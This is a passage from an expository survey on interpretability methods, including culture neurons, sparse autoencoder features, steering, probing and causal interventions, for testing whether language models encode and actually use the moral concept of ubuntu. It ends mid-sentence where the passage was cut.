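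Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries, none of them African. Ablating a country's neurons usually reduced performance most on BLEnD questions about that country, and often reduced it on questions about related countries too. Ablating the Mexican neurons, for instance, affected questions about Spain the most after those about Mexico. Results on etiquette questions showed no such clear pattern, which suggests that these neurons encode more about a country's daily life than about its norms.

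Even the top neuron for Iran contributed to the correct answer on only 38% of the Iranian questions that the model answered confidently, and it also scored high on questions about Azerbaijan. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that such neurons encode particular pieces of knowledge rather than signaling in general that a question is about Iran.

The researchers repeated the search for culture-general neurons in Gemma with etiquette questions and found 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 were also in the original set. Two random sets of this size would share fewer than 100, so everyday knowledge and etiquette share some neurons. Ablating the 6,642 found only with etiquette questions lowered accuracy on etiquette from 55.4% to 50.5%, and on everyday knowledge only from 64.2% to 62.2%. A search that used only questions about food and sport would therefore miss some of the neurons that matter for norms,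 and perhaps any that matter for ubuntu.

### A failed replication

Yamamoto and colleagues also applied the entropy method to the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, and found far fewer pure neurons for some cultures than for others:

| Culture | Culture neurons | Left after removing language neurons | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 810 | 221 | 27% |
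| Persian | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Ablating the full set of neurons for a culture increased perplexity most on that culture's texts, as in the original study, but ablating only the pure neurons had little effect. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons the method selects are really language neurons.

None of these ablations changed accuracy on cultural questions much either, but the questions were all in English, the language on which the ablations had the least effect. Unlike the replication, the original study used the base version of Gemma, and other settings, such as text length, may also have differed. Chat training might matter, since *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found that language neurons in models trained to follow instructions lie mainly in the final layers, while earlier work had found them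 at both ends of the network.

The two methods also find culture neurons in different layers, the entropy score mostly in the upper ones and the gradient score in the early and middle ones. Models seem to convert their internal representations into words of the output language in the upper layers, so neurons there may respond to word patterns typical of a culture's texts. The 56.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that models have neurons for culture separate from those for language.

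Asking about each culture in more than one language helps separate the effects of language and culture. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this with everyday questions and eight models. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian, but about one point lower on questions about Iran in Persian. The share of neurons activated by the local-language version of a question but not by the English version was also larger for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States. The effect of language may therefore depend on which culture the question is about.

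A study of ubuntu could use stories in Zulu and English, with some in each language set in KwaZulu-Natal and others in Ohio. A neuron that fired only for the Zulu stories, wherever they were set, would be responding to the language. One that fired only for the KwaZulu-Natal stories, in both languages, would be responding to something about the setting, possibly just the place names.

### Sparse autoencoders

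Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, and a model may also spread one property over many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many neurons associated with particular languages, including one for Arabic grammatical forms, but none that controlled the output language by itself.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. In its basic form, it has two steps:

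*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Here *x* is the activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is that feature's direction. The *b* terms are constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants so that *x̂* comes close to *x* while most of *z* stays at zero. It does not change the language model. The SAE has far more features than *x* has numbers (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

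In an invented example, an SAE might rewrite an activation from the story of the sick neighbour as 3 times an "illness" direction plus 2 times a "visiting" direction plus 1 times a "South African names" direction. Researchers or another language model write these labels after looking at the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

### Features for languages

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied the entropy score to SAE features instead of neurons. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, whose SAEs have about 131,000 features per layer and allow at most 32 to be active on any token. They compared 15 languages, none of them African. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts in that language, and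 less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, most of them in the middle and late layers.

Suppressing a language's features increased perplexity mainly for that language and harmed other languages less than suppressing language neurons did. Strengthening the features could make the model write in that language, but too much strengthening made the text incoherent. Counting which features were active identified a text's language almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier.

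A few of the features seemed to be cultural. Andrylie and colleagues describe some Korean ones as responding to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But a feature counted as Korean only if it was active in at least 98% of the Korean texts, and nearly all of those texts must have been about something else, so the description fits only the strongest activations. One "Japanese" feature was also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. A feature that researchers labelled "ubuntu" after reading its top examples might also respond to many other things.

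The 10% rule works for languages, which affect every token, but it would exclude any feature for ubuntu, because few sentences are about ubuntu, even in Zulu.

### Steering towards a country

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for features that distinguish countries. They used 4,334 statements about the customs and daily life of 22 countries, counting England and Scotland separately from the United Kingdom. About half came from an existing dataset that names the country in every statement, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the rest without naming the country. When they used only the existing dataset, 14% of the features selected in Gemma 2 2B were in the first layer, where they probably responded to the country names. Adding the GPT-4.1 statements reduced that share to 0.2%.

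For each statement, Khanuja and colleagues recorded every feature's highest activation on any token, because cultural content may be confined to a few words. They kept the features whose activations were most informative about the country. To steer towards Thailand, for instance, they averaged these features over the Thai statements and subtracted the average for the other countries. They used *W*_d to convert the result into a direction in the residual stream, and added a multiple of that direction while the model wrote.

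The models responded to creative prompts, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite. In Gemma 2 9B, Khanuja and colleagues compared steering with adding "I am from Thailand", or the name of another country, to the prompt. Two language models judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. They judged its cultural references rarer in 53% and more common in 17%. Steering combined with a prompt that named the country beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons for faithfulness and 59% for rarity.

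These figures probably overstate how well steering works. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the weakest steering that kept the text fluent and scored higher than naming the country, and they do not describe using a separate set of prompts to make this choice. The judges may also have rewarded stereotypes. A steered "Indian" product review advertised a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma and received 7 out of 10 for faithfulness.

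The automatic labels mostly refer to nationalities, places, food and politics. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil, and the top features for Russia concern international sanctions. The leading early-layer features for South Korea are labeled "Asian ethnicities and cultures" and "Chinese people and culture". Those for Thailand are the same "Asian ethnicities and cultures" feature and a feature for African geography.

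Yet Thailand was one of the countries where steering worked best, with steering winning 19 of 25 comparisons for faithfulness. The labels may be inaccurate, or many general features may together carry information that none carries alone. In either case, a model could represent ubuntu without having a feature labelled "ubuntu".

In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) found cultural features that stayed the same when the text was paraphrased or the task changed. Ablating these features made the model worse at tasks that depend on culture. Zou and colleagues conclude that the features encode meaning rather than particular words. However, a paraphrase usually keeps the subject of a text, so a feature for Japanese food could pass the same test.

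### From a culture to one moral concept

A unit selective for South African texts might respond to names such as Thandiwe or Durban. To test this, a researcher could move the ubuntu stories to Ohio, give the characters American names, and write other stories about selfish people in Durban. A unit for ubuntu should be active on the first group but not the second. Some of the stories without ubuntu should involve care, as in the matched scenarios for probes.

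Searching through so many units also produces false positives. Suppose a researcher has ten ubuntu stories and ten care stories. A feature unrelated to the difference between them has a 1 in 184,756 chance of activating more strongly on every ubuntu story than on every care story. Among two million such features, about 11 would do this by chance. The actual number would be lower because many features would be inactive in all 20 stories. The researcher would still have to confirm any promising feature on new stories.

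The usual ways of choosing features also favour broad differences between countries. Khanuja and colleagues ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the country. Suppose all 22 countries have the same number of statements and each feature is either on or off. A feature that is on for every statement from half the countries, and for no others, has a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it is on for every statement from just one country, it has 0.18. A feature for a moral concept might be on for only 5% of one country's statements and never for another country's. It would have about 0.007 nats and rank far below a feature for olive oil.

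None of these studies was likely to detect ubuntu. The steering study included only one African country, Egypt. BLEnD has questions about Algeria, Ethiopia and Nigeria, but none about southern Africa.

An SAE may also have no feature for a rare concept, because training rewards features that reduce the average error. Suppose a feature for ubuntu would reduce the squared error by 50, but only on one token in a million. It would then reduce the average error by 0.00005. A feature that separates two common kinds of politeness might reduce the squared error by only 1, but on one token in a thousand, which would reduce the average error by 0.001. This reduction is 20 times as large, so an SAE with a limited number of features would tend to learn the politeness feature first. Training the SAE on more text about ubuntu would make the ubuntu feature reduce the average error more.

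A researcher can check whether an SAE has missed the concept by training the same ubuntu probe twice, once on the original activations *x* and once on the reconstructions *x̂*. If the first probe distinguishes new ubuntu stories from care stories and the second does not, the SAE has lost information that was in the original activations. If both succeed but no single feature separates the stories, the information is spread over several features.

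A single SAE feature would have the same difficulty with Metz's account as a linear probe, because its activation is a weighted sum cut off at zero.

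## Why information that can be decoded may not be used

Probes, concept directions and SAE features all describe what a model's activations contain. Finding ubuntu by any of these methods shows that it is decodable, meaning that an outside classifier can recover it from the activations. The model uses the information only if it affects the output through the model's later computation. A model could encode ubuntu accurately and still give the same advice about sick neighbours as a model that did not encode it at all.

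### A model with two numbers

A toy model whose activation has only two numbers makes the argument exact. The first number, *x*₁, is 1 if someone in the story relieves another person's need and 0 if not. The second, *x*₂, is 1 if the story shows ubuntu and 0 if not. The output is a score for how warmly the model praises the act, and the later layers compute it from the first number alone:

praise = 2*x*₁ + 1

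| Story | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Praise | Praise with *x*₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings medicine and eats with the family | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prepares a festival with neighbours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays for medicine but will not visit | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Returns the extra change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A probe with weights (0, 1) has an AUROC of 1 for ubuntu, but removing *x*₂ changes none of the scores. The model praises the man who refuses to visit as warmly as the one who eats with the family.

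A probe's accuracy depends only on the activations and the labels. Changing the output rule to 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1 would make the model use ubuntu, but the activations, the probe and its AUROC would stay the same. No probe of these activations could distinguish the two models, however accurate or flexible. The same is true of SAE features and cosines between directions, because they also come from the activations.

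Checking whether the model's answers agree with the probe doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. If the researcher had tested only the first and last stories in the table, praise would have gone up and down with ubuntu, because care and ubuntu coincide in those two.

Language models always contain some information that cannot affect the next word. A model predicts that word from the last layer's output at the final position. The last layer's attention uses the previous layer's output at the other positions, so the last layer's own output at those positions has no effect on the prediction. A probe trained on the last layer's output, averaged over a whole story, therefore draws mostly on numbers that cannot affect the model's answer.

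### Information that a linear probe misses

The reverse can also happen. In another invented model, the first number is 1 if a sick neighbour wants company and −1 if he would rather be alone. The second is 1 if the man next door visits and −1 if he stays away. The man is considerate when the two numbers match, and two neurons are enough to compute this:

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The sum is 2 when the numbers match and 0 when they differ. If the model bases its verdict on this sum, changing the sign of either number reverses the verdict.

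A linear probe on the two numbers could not separate the considerate cases from the inconsiderate ones. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the two considerate cases score *w*₁ + *w*₂ and −(*w*₁ + *w*₂), while the two inconsiderate ones score *w*₁ − *w*₂ and −(*w*₁ − *w*₂). Both pairs are symmetrical around zero, so if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. A probe on the output of the two neurons would succeed. A probe's success can therefore depend on whether the researcher applies it before or after the model has computed the concept.

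### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science usually hold that a representation must do more than carry information. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for deciding whether part of a language model represents a property, and uses probes to make them testable.

The information criterion requires a pattern of activations to carry information about the property. Harding counts it as met if a probe succeeds on new examples. The probe's average loss, which is the penalty for giving the right label a low probability, also sets a minimum for the amount of information:

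*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

Here *I*(*Z*; *h*) is the mutual information between the label *Z* and the activation *h*, and *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before observing *h*. If half the stories show ubuntu, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about ubuntu.

The use criterion requires the system to use that information to perform a task. To test it, a researcher changes an activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay nearly the same. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. In an example that Harding takes from a referee, a model predicts the next word after "the man with the children", giving "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and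 plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the change is unrelated to singular and plural.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that the man who pays but will not visit did something wrong. If that probability depends on information about ubuntu, removing this information from the activations should lower it. The probability that the honest customer did something wrong should stay the same, since ubuntu is irrelevant to that case. If it also changes, the intervention probably damaged something else.

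The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activation could be wrong about a particular input. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because the activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation so that probes label "waltzes" a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

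A researcher could test for misrepresentation of ubuntu with the story of the politician who eats with a sick neighbour's family only to win votes. If a model praised him for ubuntu, and moving the activation towards "no ubuntu" corrected the answer, the model would have misrepresented the story. If the activations carried no information about ubuntu in any story, the model would have no representation of ubuntu that could be wrong. The test needs a correct label for the story, so its result can depend on whether the researcher follows Metz or the welfare reading.

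Other philosophical work disputes parts of this framework. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes versions of Harding's first two criteria but calls the third redundant for its purposes. An ubuntu study would still benefit from the third criterion, because a theory of what the model represents should help explain both its right and wrong answers.

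Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, and treats the tests as ideals that experiments approximate. Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers decode a property, so researchers have to try several plausible probes. Two properties may also be so closely correlated that no intervention changes one without changing the other. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which one the model represents. If ubuntu and care were correlated this closely, there might be no fact about which of them the model represents.

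### Early experiments on grammar

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses the grammatical information that probes can decode from its activations. For each property, they removed every linear direction they could find and measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe detected broad parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

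Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For one type of network, a probe still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses.

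### The features behind a probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to examine a probe for truth. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how strongly each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights. They then ranked them by the gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes as the feature's activation changes. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would produce fewer than one. For lists of 16 to 200 features, the overlap was 11–14%.

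They then ablated three groups of equal size and counted how many answers flipped from "True" to "False" or the reverse:

| Features removed | Flipped, five resamples (23 features) | Flipped, held-out statements (28 features) |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings ("shared") | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing 54 shared features raised the flip rate to 27%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the ablations had not simply broken it. In the main experiment, removing the probe-only features flipped fewer answers than removing the shared ones, but changed the probe's score about five times as much.

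These results are weaker evidence against probes than the paper's title suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, so the model used at least some of the information the probe decoded. On held-out statements, the difference between the shared and probe-only features was also fairly small.

Neither ranking takes account of how active a feature is. A feature with an activation of zero adds nothing to the probe's score, however well its direction aligns with the probe. Removing it cannot change the answer either, however steep the gradient. Another comparison, with 16 features in each set, shows how much this matters:

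| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6% |
| Shared | 12.1% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The features with the steepest gradients flipped slightly fewer answers than those best aligned with the probe. The 12% figure is therefore an overlap between two imperfect rankings, and it does not measure how much of the information decoded by the probe is used by the model. The features that contributed most to the probe's score flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction did.

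The study shows that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter, though it covers only one layer of one model and one kind of question. A researcher who ablated the 16 features best aligned with an ubuntu probe and saw little change could not conclude that the model ignores ubuntu. A better test would be to ablate the features that contribute most to the probe's score in actual stories.

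### A gap in both directions

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a single 12-layer image model that they had trained to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. The model keeps one activation for each patch of the image and another for a summary position, which gathers information from the patches.

To see which activations mattered, Huang and Chang copied activations from a model's run on one image into its run on another. The first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. Copying the square's middle-layer activation into the second run changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Since the square was in both images, its activation must have carried information about the rest of the first image. Yet linear probes recovered the total count poorly from such activations.

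| Activation | Can a linear probe recover the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shapes, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary position, middle layers | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary position, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that a change to the summary position in the middle layers does not last because that position is still receiving information from the patches. By the final layers, the model takes little or no further information from the patches, as with the earlier positions in a language model.

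Copying replaces the whole activation, so the experiment does not show that the count itself caused the changes. When the images had more shapes, copying often raised the answer, but not to the right total. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but all the results came from one model.

The best layer for decoding a concept may therefore be a bad place to test whether the model uses it. If a probe for ubuntu did best at layer 20, a researcher should still intervene at earlier and later layers before concluding that ubuntu has no effect.

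### The representation–intervention gap

Hsieh and Lian, who proposed usage clouds for comparing concepts across languages, also suggest expressing the mismatch as a single number. Their representation–intervention gap is

gap = π − ι

where π is a probe's accuracy above chance and ι is the effect of an intervention on a task, both scaled from 0 to 1. For example, a probe that classifies 90% of a balanced set of ubuntu stories correctly is 80% of the way from guessing to perfection, so π is 0.8. If an intervention on ubuntu has only a tenth of the largest possible effect on the model's advice, ι is 0.1 and the gap is 0.7. A negative gap would mean that the intervention had a strong effect although the probe did badly.

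Hsieh and Lian hypothesise that culturally specific concepts tend to have large gaps. But a clumsy intervention can also produce a large gap, even if the model relies on the concept. As with a failed probe, repeating the measurement for the concept of care would help rule out a general fault in the method.

Their own test used Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, and nine multilingual models with 3.3 to 32 billion parameters. For π, they measured how similar the models' activations for Yami were to those for other languages. In all nine models, the three languages closest to Yami, out of eleven compared, belonged to its own family, Austronesian. However, the similarity mostly followed the amount of text available in each language. In a wider comparison, distance from Yami correlated at 0.88 with the logarithm of that amount, and Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa were about as close to Yami as the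 Austronesian languages.

For ι, Hsieh and Lian trained the models further on 24,526 pairs of Yami and Chinese texts. In one version, they trained at most 1% of the neurons in the MLPs, chosen for Yami with the entropy score. In another, they trained the same number of random neurons. On BLEU, a translation score from 0 to 100, training the chosen neurons scored an average of 0.29 points higher than training random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 1.24. It scored higher in six of the nine models. Training without the restriction scored higher than both, 3.75 points above training the chosen neurons.

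Hsieh and Lian conclude that the models encode a regularity that this intervention cannot exploit. The experiment is only loosely connected to their formula, because it uses similarity between languages in place of a probe's accuracy. The fact that Yami resembles Filipino, or that both have little text online, is also not the information a model needs to translate a Yami sentence.

Restricted fine-tuning tests whether a set of neurons is a good place to add new knowledge, while the use criterion concerns what the model already does with the information it has. Every version of the training also adjusted the attention components without restriction. Most of the learning may have happened there, which would reduce any difference between training the chosen neurons and training random ones. The entropy score may also select neurons that indicate a text's language but do little to translate it.

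Finally, as Hsieh and Lian acknowledge, finding no clear difference among nine models does not show that the two sets of neurons are equivalent. The interval includes an advantage of more than one BLEU point, about a third of what the models gained from unrestricted training. Hsieh and Lian call the study a first test of their hypothesis, and it provides little evidence about whether models use what they encode about a concept such as ubuntu.

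### Whether training would keep useless information

One objection is that training should remove information that doesn't help a model predict text. On this view, if a model encodes the concept of ubuntu, the concept must have helped it predict text, so the model must use it.

Training reduces a model's errors, so it does little to remove information that causes none. In the toy model, the output does not depend on *x*₂, so removing *x*₂ would not improve any prediction. Layers also add to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

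Ravichander and colleagues showed this by training a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it in the network's activations well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of it and did the task equally well. These networks were much simpler than today's language models.

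Information can also remain from an earlier stage of training. In the same study, the networks normally started with word vectors that had been trained on other text. When they started with random vectors, the accuracy of the tense probe for one type of network fell from 82% to 61%. Similarly, a language model might have learned about ubuntu because this helped it predict South African novels, and might still encode the concept after chat training has taught it to give advice without using the concept.

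A linear probe could compute a score for ubuntu even if the model never does. The model may have learned separate features for visiting, kinship and shared meals, each useful for predicting text, and the probe could add them up. Unlike the letter *c*, ubuntu is not written on the page, so the model would have to work it out from the story, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. A comparison with an untrained model could confirm that training produced whatever the probe detects, but that may be only the separate features.

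### Use in another task or at another point

One valid objection is that information with no effect on one task may matter for another. For example, removing information about the ends of phrases did not harm BERT when it could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier than the stage they tested.

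Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets such as "([{}])" in the right order. Probes could partly recover how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were in the nesting structure. Removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance had no measurable effect on accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by about 20 percentage points.

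When Sharma and colleagues removed directions from the final layer's activations, where they had fitted their probes, the model did not seem to use the information, but that removal may have come too late to affect the choice of bracket. When they instead removed eight related dimensions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. They do not report a random control for this test, so removing any eight dimensions may have caused part of the drop.

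A model may also store a concept such as ubuntu in two places and be able to use either copy. Removing one would then leave its moral verdicts unchanged, even though the model relies on the concept. Harding mentions such backup mechanisms as a reason for caution, and points out that removing linear information can leave nonlinear information behind. An intervention that has no effect therefore supports only a narrow claim, for example that removing a particular direction at a particular layer did not change the model's moral verdicts.

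Harding's criteria reflect this by making representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this relativity makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. A researcher can recover some generality by testing several tasks. For ubuntu, these might include judging an act, advising someone, continuing a story and translating a Zulu sentence. The claim that the model uses the concept would be much stronger if ubuntu affected all four tasks than if it affected only one.

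Even many failed tests cannot prove that a model never uses a concept. But if a model uses a concept in one task, that is not evidence that it uses the concept in another. For example, a model that relies on ubuntu to continue a Zulu novel may still advise a man with a sick neighbour without applying it, and tell him that sending money is enough.

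## How interventions test whether a concept is used

To find out whether a model uses what it encodes about ubuntu, a researcher has to change that information while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Four common ways to do this are to erase a direction, steer along it, copy activations from one run into another, or use training to find the part of the activation that plays a specified role.

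### Four ways to change an activation

Let *h* be an activation and *d* a concept direction of length 1. Erasure removes whatever part of *h* lies along *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*d·h*)*d*

For the activation *h* = (2, −1, 3) and the direction *d* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), *d·h* is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a score of zero along *d*. The later layers then compute the answer from the new activation. If this changes the answer and a suitable control does not, the answer depended on something along that direction.

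A score of zero can be abnormal. If ordinary stories score between 3 and 5, zero is as far from their average of 4 as 8 is, so setting the score to 4 would be safer. Erasing one direction may also leave the concept in others. The usual remedy is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, erases its direction, and repeats this on what remains. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes how amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues applied to grammar, uses INLP to remove everything a linear probe could use.

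Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

With α = 2, the activation above becomes (3.2, −1, 4.6), and its score rises from 3.6 to 5.6. If the model now advises the man to visit his sick neighbour, adding this direction at this strength is enough to change its advice.

Activation patching uses two runs of the model, a source and a base. The researcher records an activation in the source run and puts it in the same place in the base run. Replacing the whole activation shows whether that place carries a difference that affects the answer. To test a single direction, the researcher copies only the score along it:

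*h*′ = *h*_base + (*d·h*_source − *d·h*_base)*d*

If the source text has a score of 1, the base activation changes from (2, −1, 3) to (0.44, −1, 0.92). Researchers don't have to choose an intervention strength, because the new score comes from a real text.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction or subspace to copy. The researcher first writes down a simple causal account of the task, for example that the model works out whether an act shares in a family's life and recommends it if so. This account predicts how the base answer should change if that one variable took its value from the source. DAS then learns a matrix *P*, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and copies the part of the activation that they span:

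*h*′ = *h*_base + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that training minimises −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(predicted answer) over *N* pairs of texts and leaves the model fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. Because the search was trained to produce those answers, a high accuracy shows that some subspace can play the role described in the researcher's account, but not that it ordinarily does so in the model.

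### Needing a representation and being able to change the answer with it

Erasure and steering can give different results for the same concept. Suppose a model's verdict is the smaller of two scores, one for good-will and one for shared identity. Erasing shared identity from a story that has both lowers the verdict to zero, so the verdict depends on it. But adding shared identity by steering changes nothing if the story lacks good-will. If the verdict is instead the larger of two copies of the same ubuntu score, raising either copy raises the verdict, but erasing only one has no effect.

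Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often blur this distinction. A successful patch shows that changing a component is sufficient to shift the output, but researchers then call that component "the" mechanism. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by disrupting a component in a normal run and by restoring it in a disrupted one. They add that even both tests together do not rule out other routes to the same answer.

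### A worked test for ubuntu

The test needs dilemmas in which ubuntu and care recommend different acts. Here is one:

A man's cousin has died. He can pay all of the family's overdue medical bills if he keeps working this week, but only a small part of them if he travels home to bury his cousin and mourn with the family.

Care, in the sense of relieving need, favours working. Metz's account gives a strong case for travelling, though people who know the tradition would have to confirm this for each dilemma. Loyalty to relatives also favours travelling, so other dilemmas should involve people outside the man's own group, such as newcomers who have invited the whole street to mourn with them.

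The researcher also needs items on which only care matters. For example, an anonymous donor might choose between painkillers for a hospital and new carpets for its offices. Neither choice creates a relationship between the donor and anyone else. In both sets, the model answers "A" or "B", and the researcher swaps the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward one letter.

The ubuntu and care directions may overlap. If *u* and *c* are the two directions and their cosine is 0.5, erasing *u* would also remove some of the care score. The researcher can avoid this by erasing only the part of *u* outside care, rescaled to length 1:

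*e* = (*u* − 0.5*c*) / √0.75

Erasing a random direction is too weak a control. In 4,000 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it hardly changes the activation. A fairer control moves the activation as far as the ubuntu erasure did, but in a random direction. The table gives invented results, averaged over all the items in each set.

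| Intervention | Probability of travelling (conflict dilemmas) | Probability of choosing pain relief (care-only items) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 88% |
| Erase ubuntu (*e*) | 35% | 87% |
| Erase care (*c*) | 91% | 57% |
| Random change of the same size | 75% | 88% |

Erasing ubuntu moves the model towards the act that care recommends and leaves the care-only answers almost the same. Erasing care does the reverse. General damage to the model would probably have pushed both columns towards 50%, but the first column fell well below that. The researcher should repeat the control with many random directions. If erasing ubuntu had a larger effect than erasing any of 50 random directions, the chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 51.

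Patching can then test whether changing the ubuntu score is enough to shift the model's answer. In a second version of the dilemma, the family has asked to mourn in private, so ubuntu no longer favours the journey. Suppose the log odds of travelling are 1.2 in the original and −0.8 in the second version, a gap of 2. Copying the score along *e* from the original run into the second raises the log odds to 0.4, which closes 60% of the gap. Copying the whole activation at that place closes 70%. Respect for the family's wishes could also explain part of the gap, so the result for the single direction is more informative.

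These are the patterns that would support each conclusion:

| Conclusion | Probes on new stories | Conflict dilemmas after erasing ubuntu | Care-only items after erasing ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fail for ubuntu, succeed for care | Same as random | Same as random |
| Merged with care | Succeed against neutral stories but cannot separate ubuntu from care | Same as erasing care | Worse, as when erasing care |
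| Encoded but unused | Separate ubuntu from care | Same as random, at every layer tested | Same as random |
| Used | Separate ubuntu from care | Shift towards the act that care recommends | Almost unchanged |

In the "merged" row, the researcher erases the full direction *u*, because the part outside care would be mostly noise if the concepts were merged. If the probes separate the concepts but erasing *e* changes both sets of answers, the erasure has probably damaged care too, and the test is inconclusive. To rule out a combination of related concepts, the researcher would also have to remove the loyalty and solidarity directions from *u*.

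The "unused" row needs the most evidence. The drop from 88% to 57% after erasing care shows that the method can change this model's answers. This makes a null result for ubuntu more credible, but the model might still use ubuntu at another layer or in another form.

### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

Erasing a concept from a model's activations can leave some of it behind or remove other information too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems by training validation probes on separate data and applying them to the changed activations.

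Completeness is how fully an intervention has changed its target. After a perfect erasure, a validation probe should give each of the target's *k* possible values the same probability. The score is

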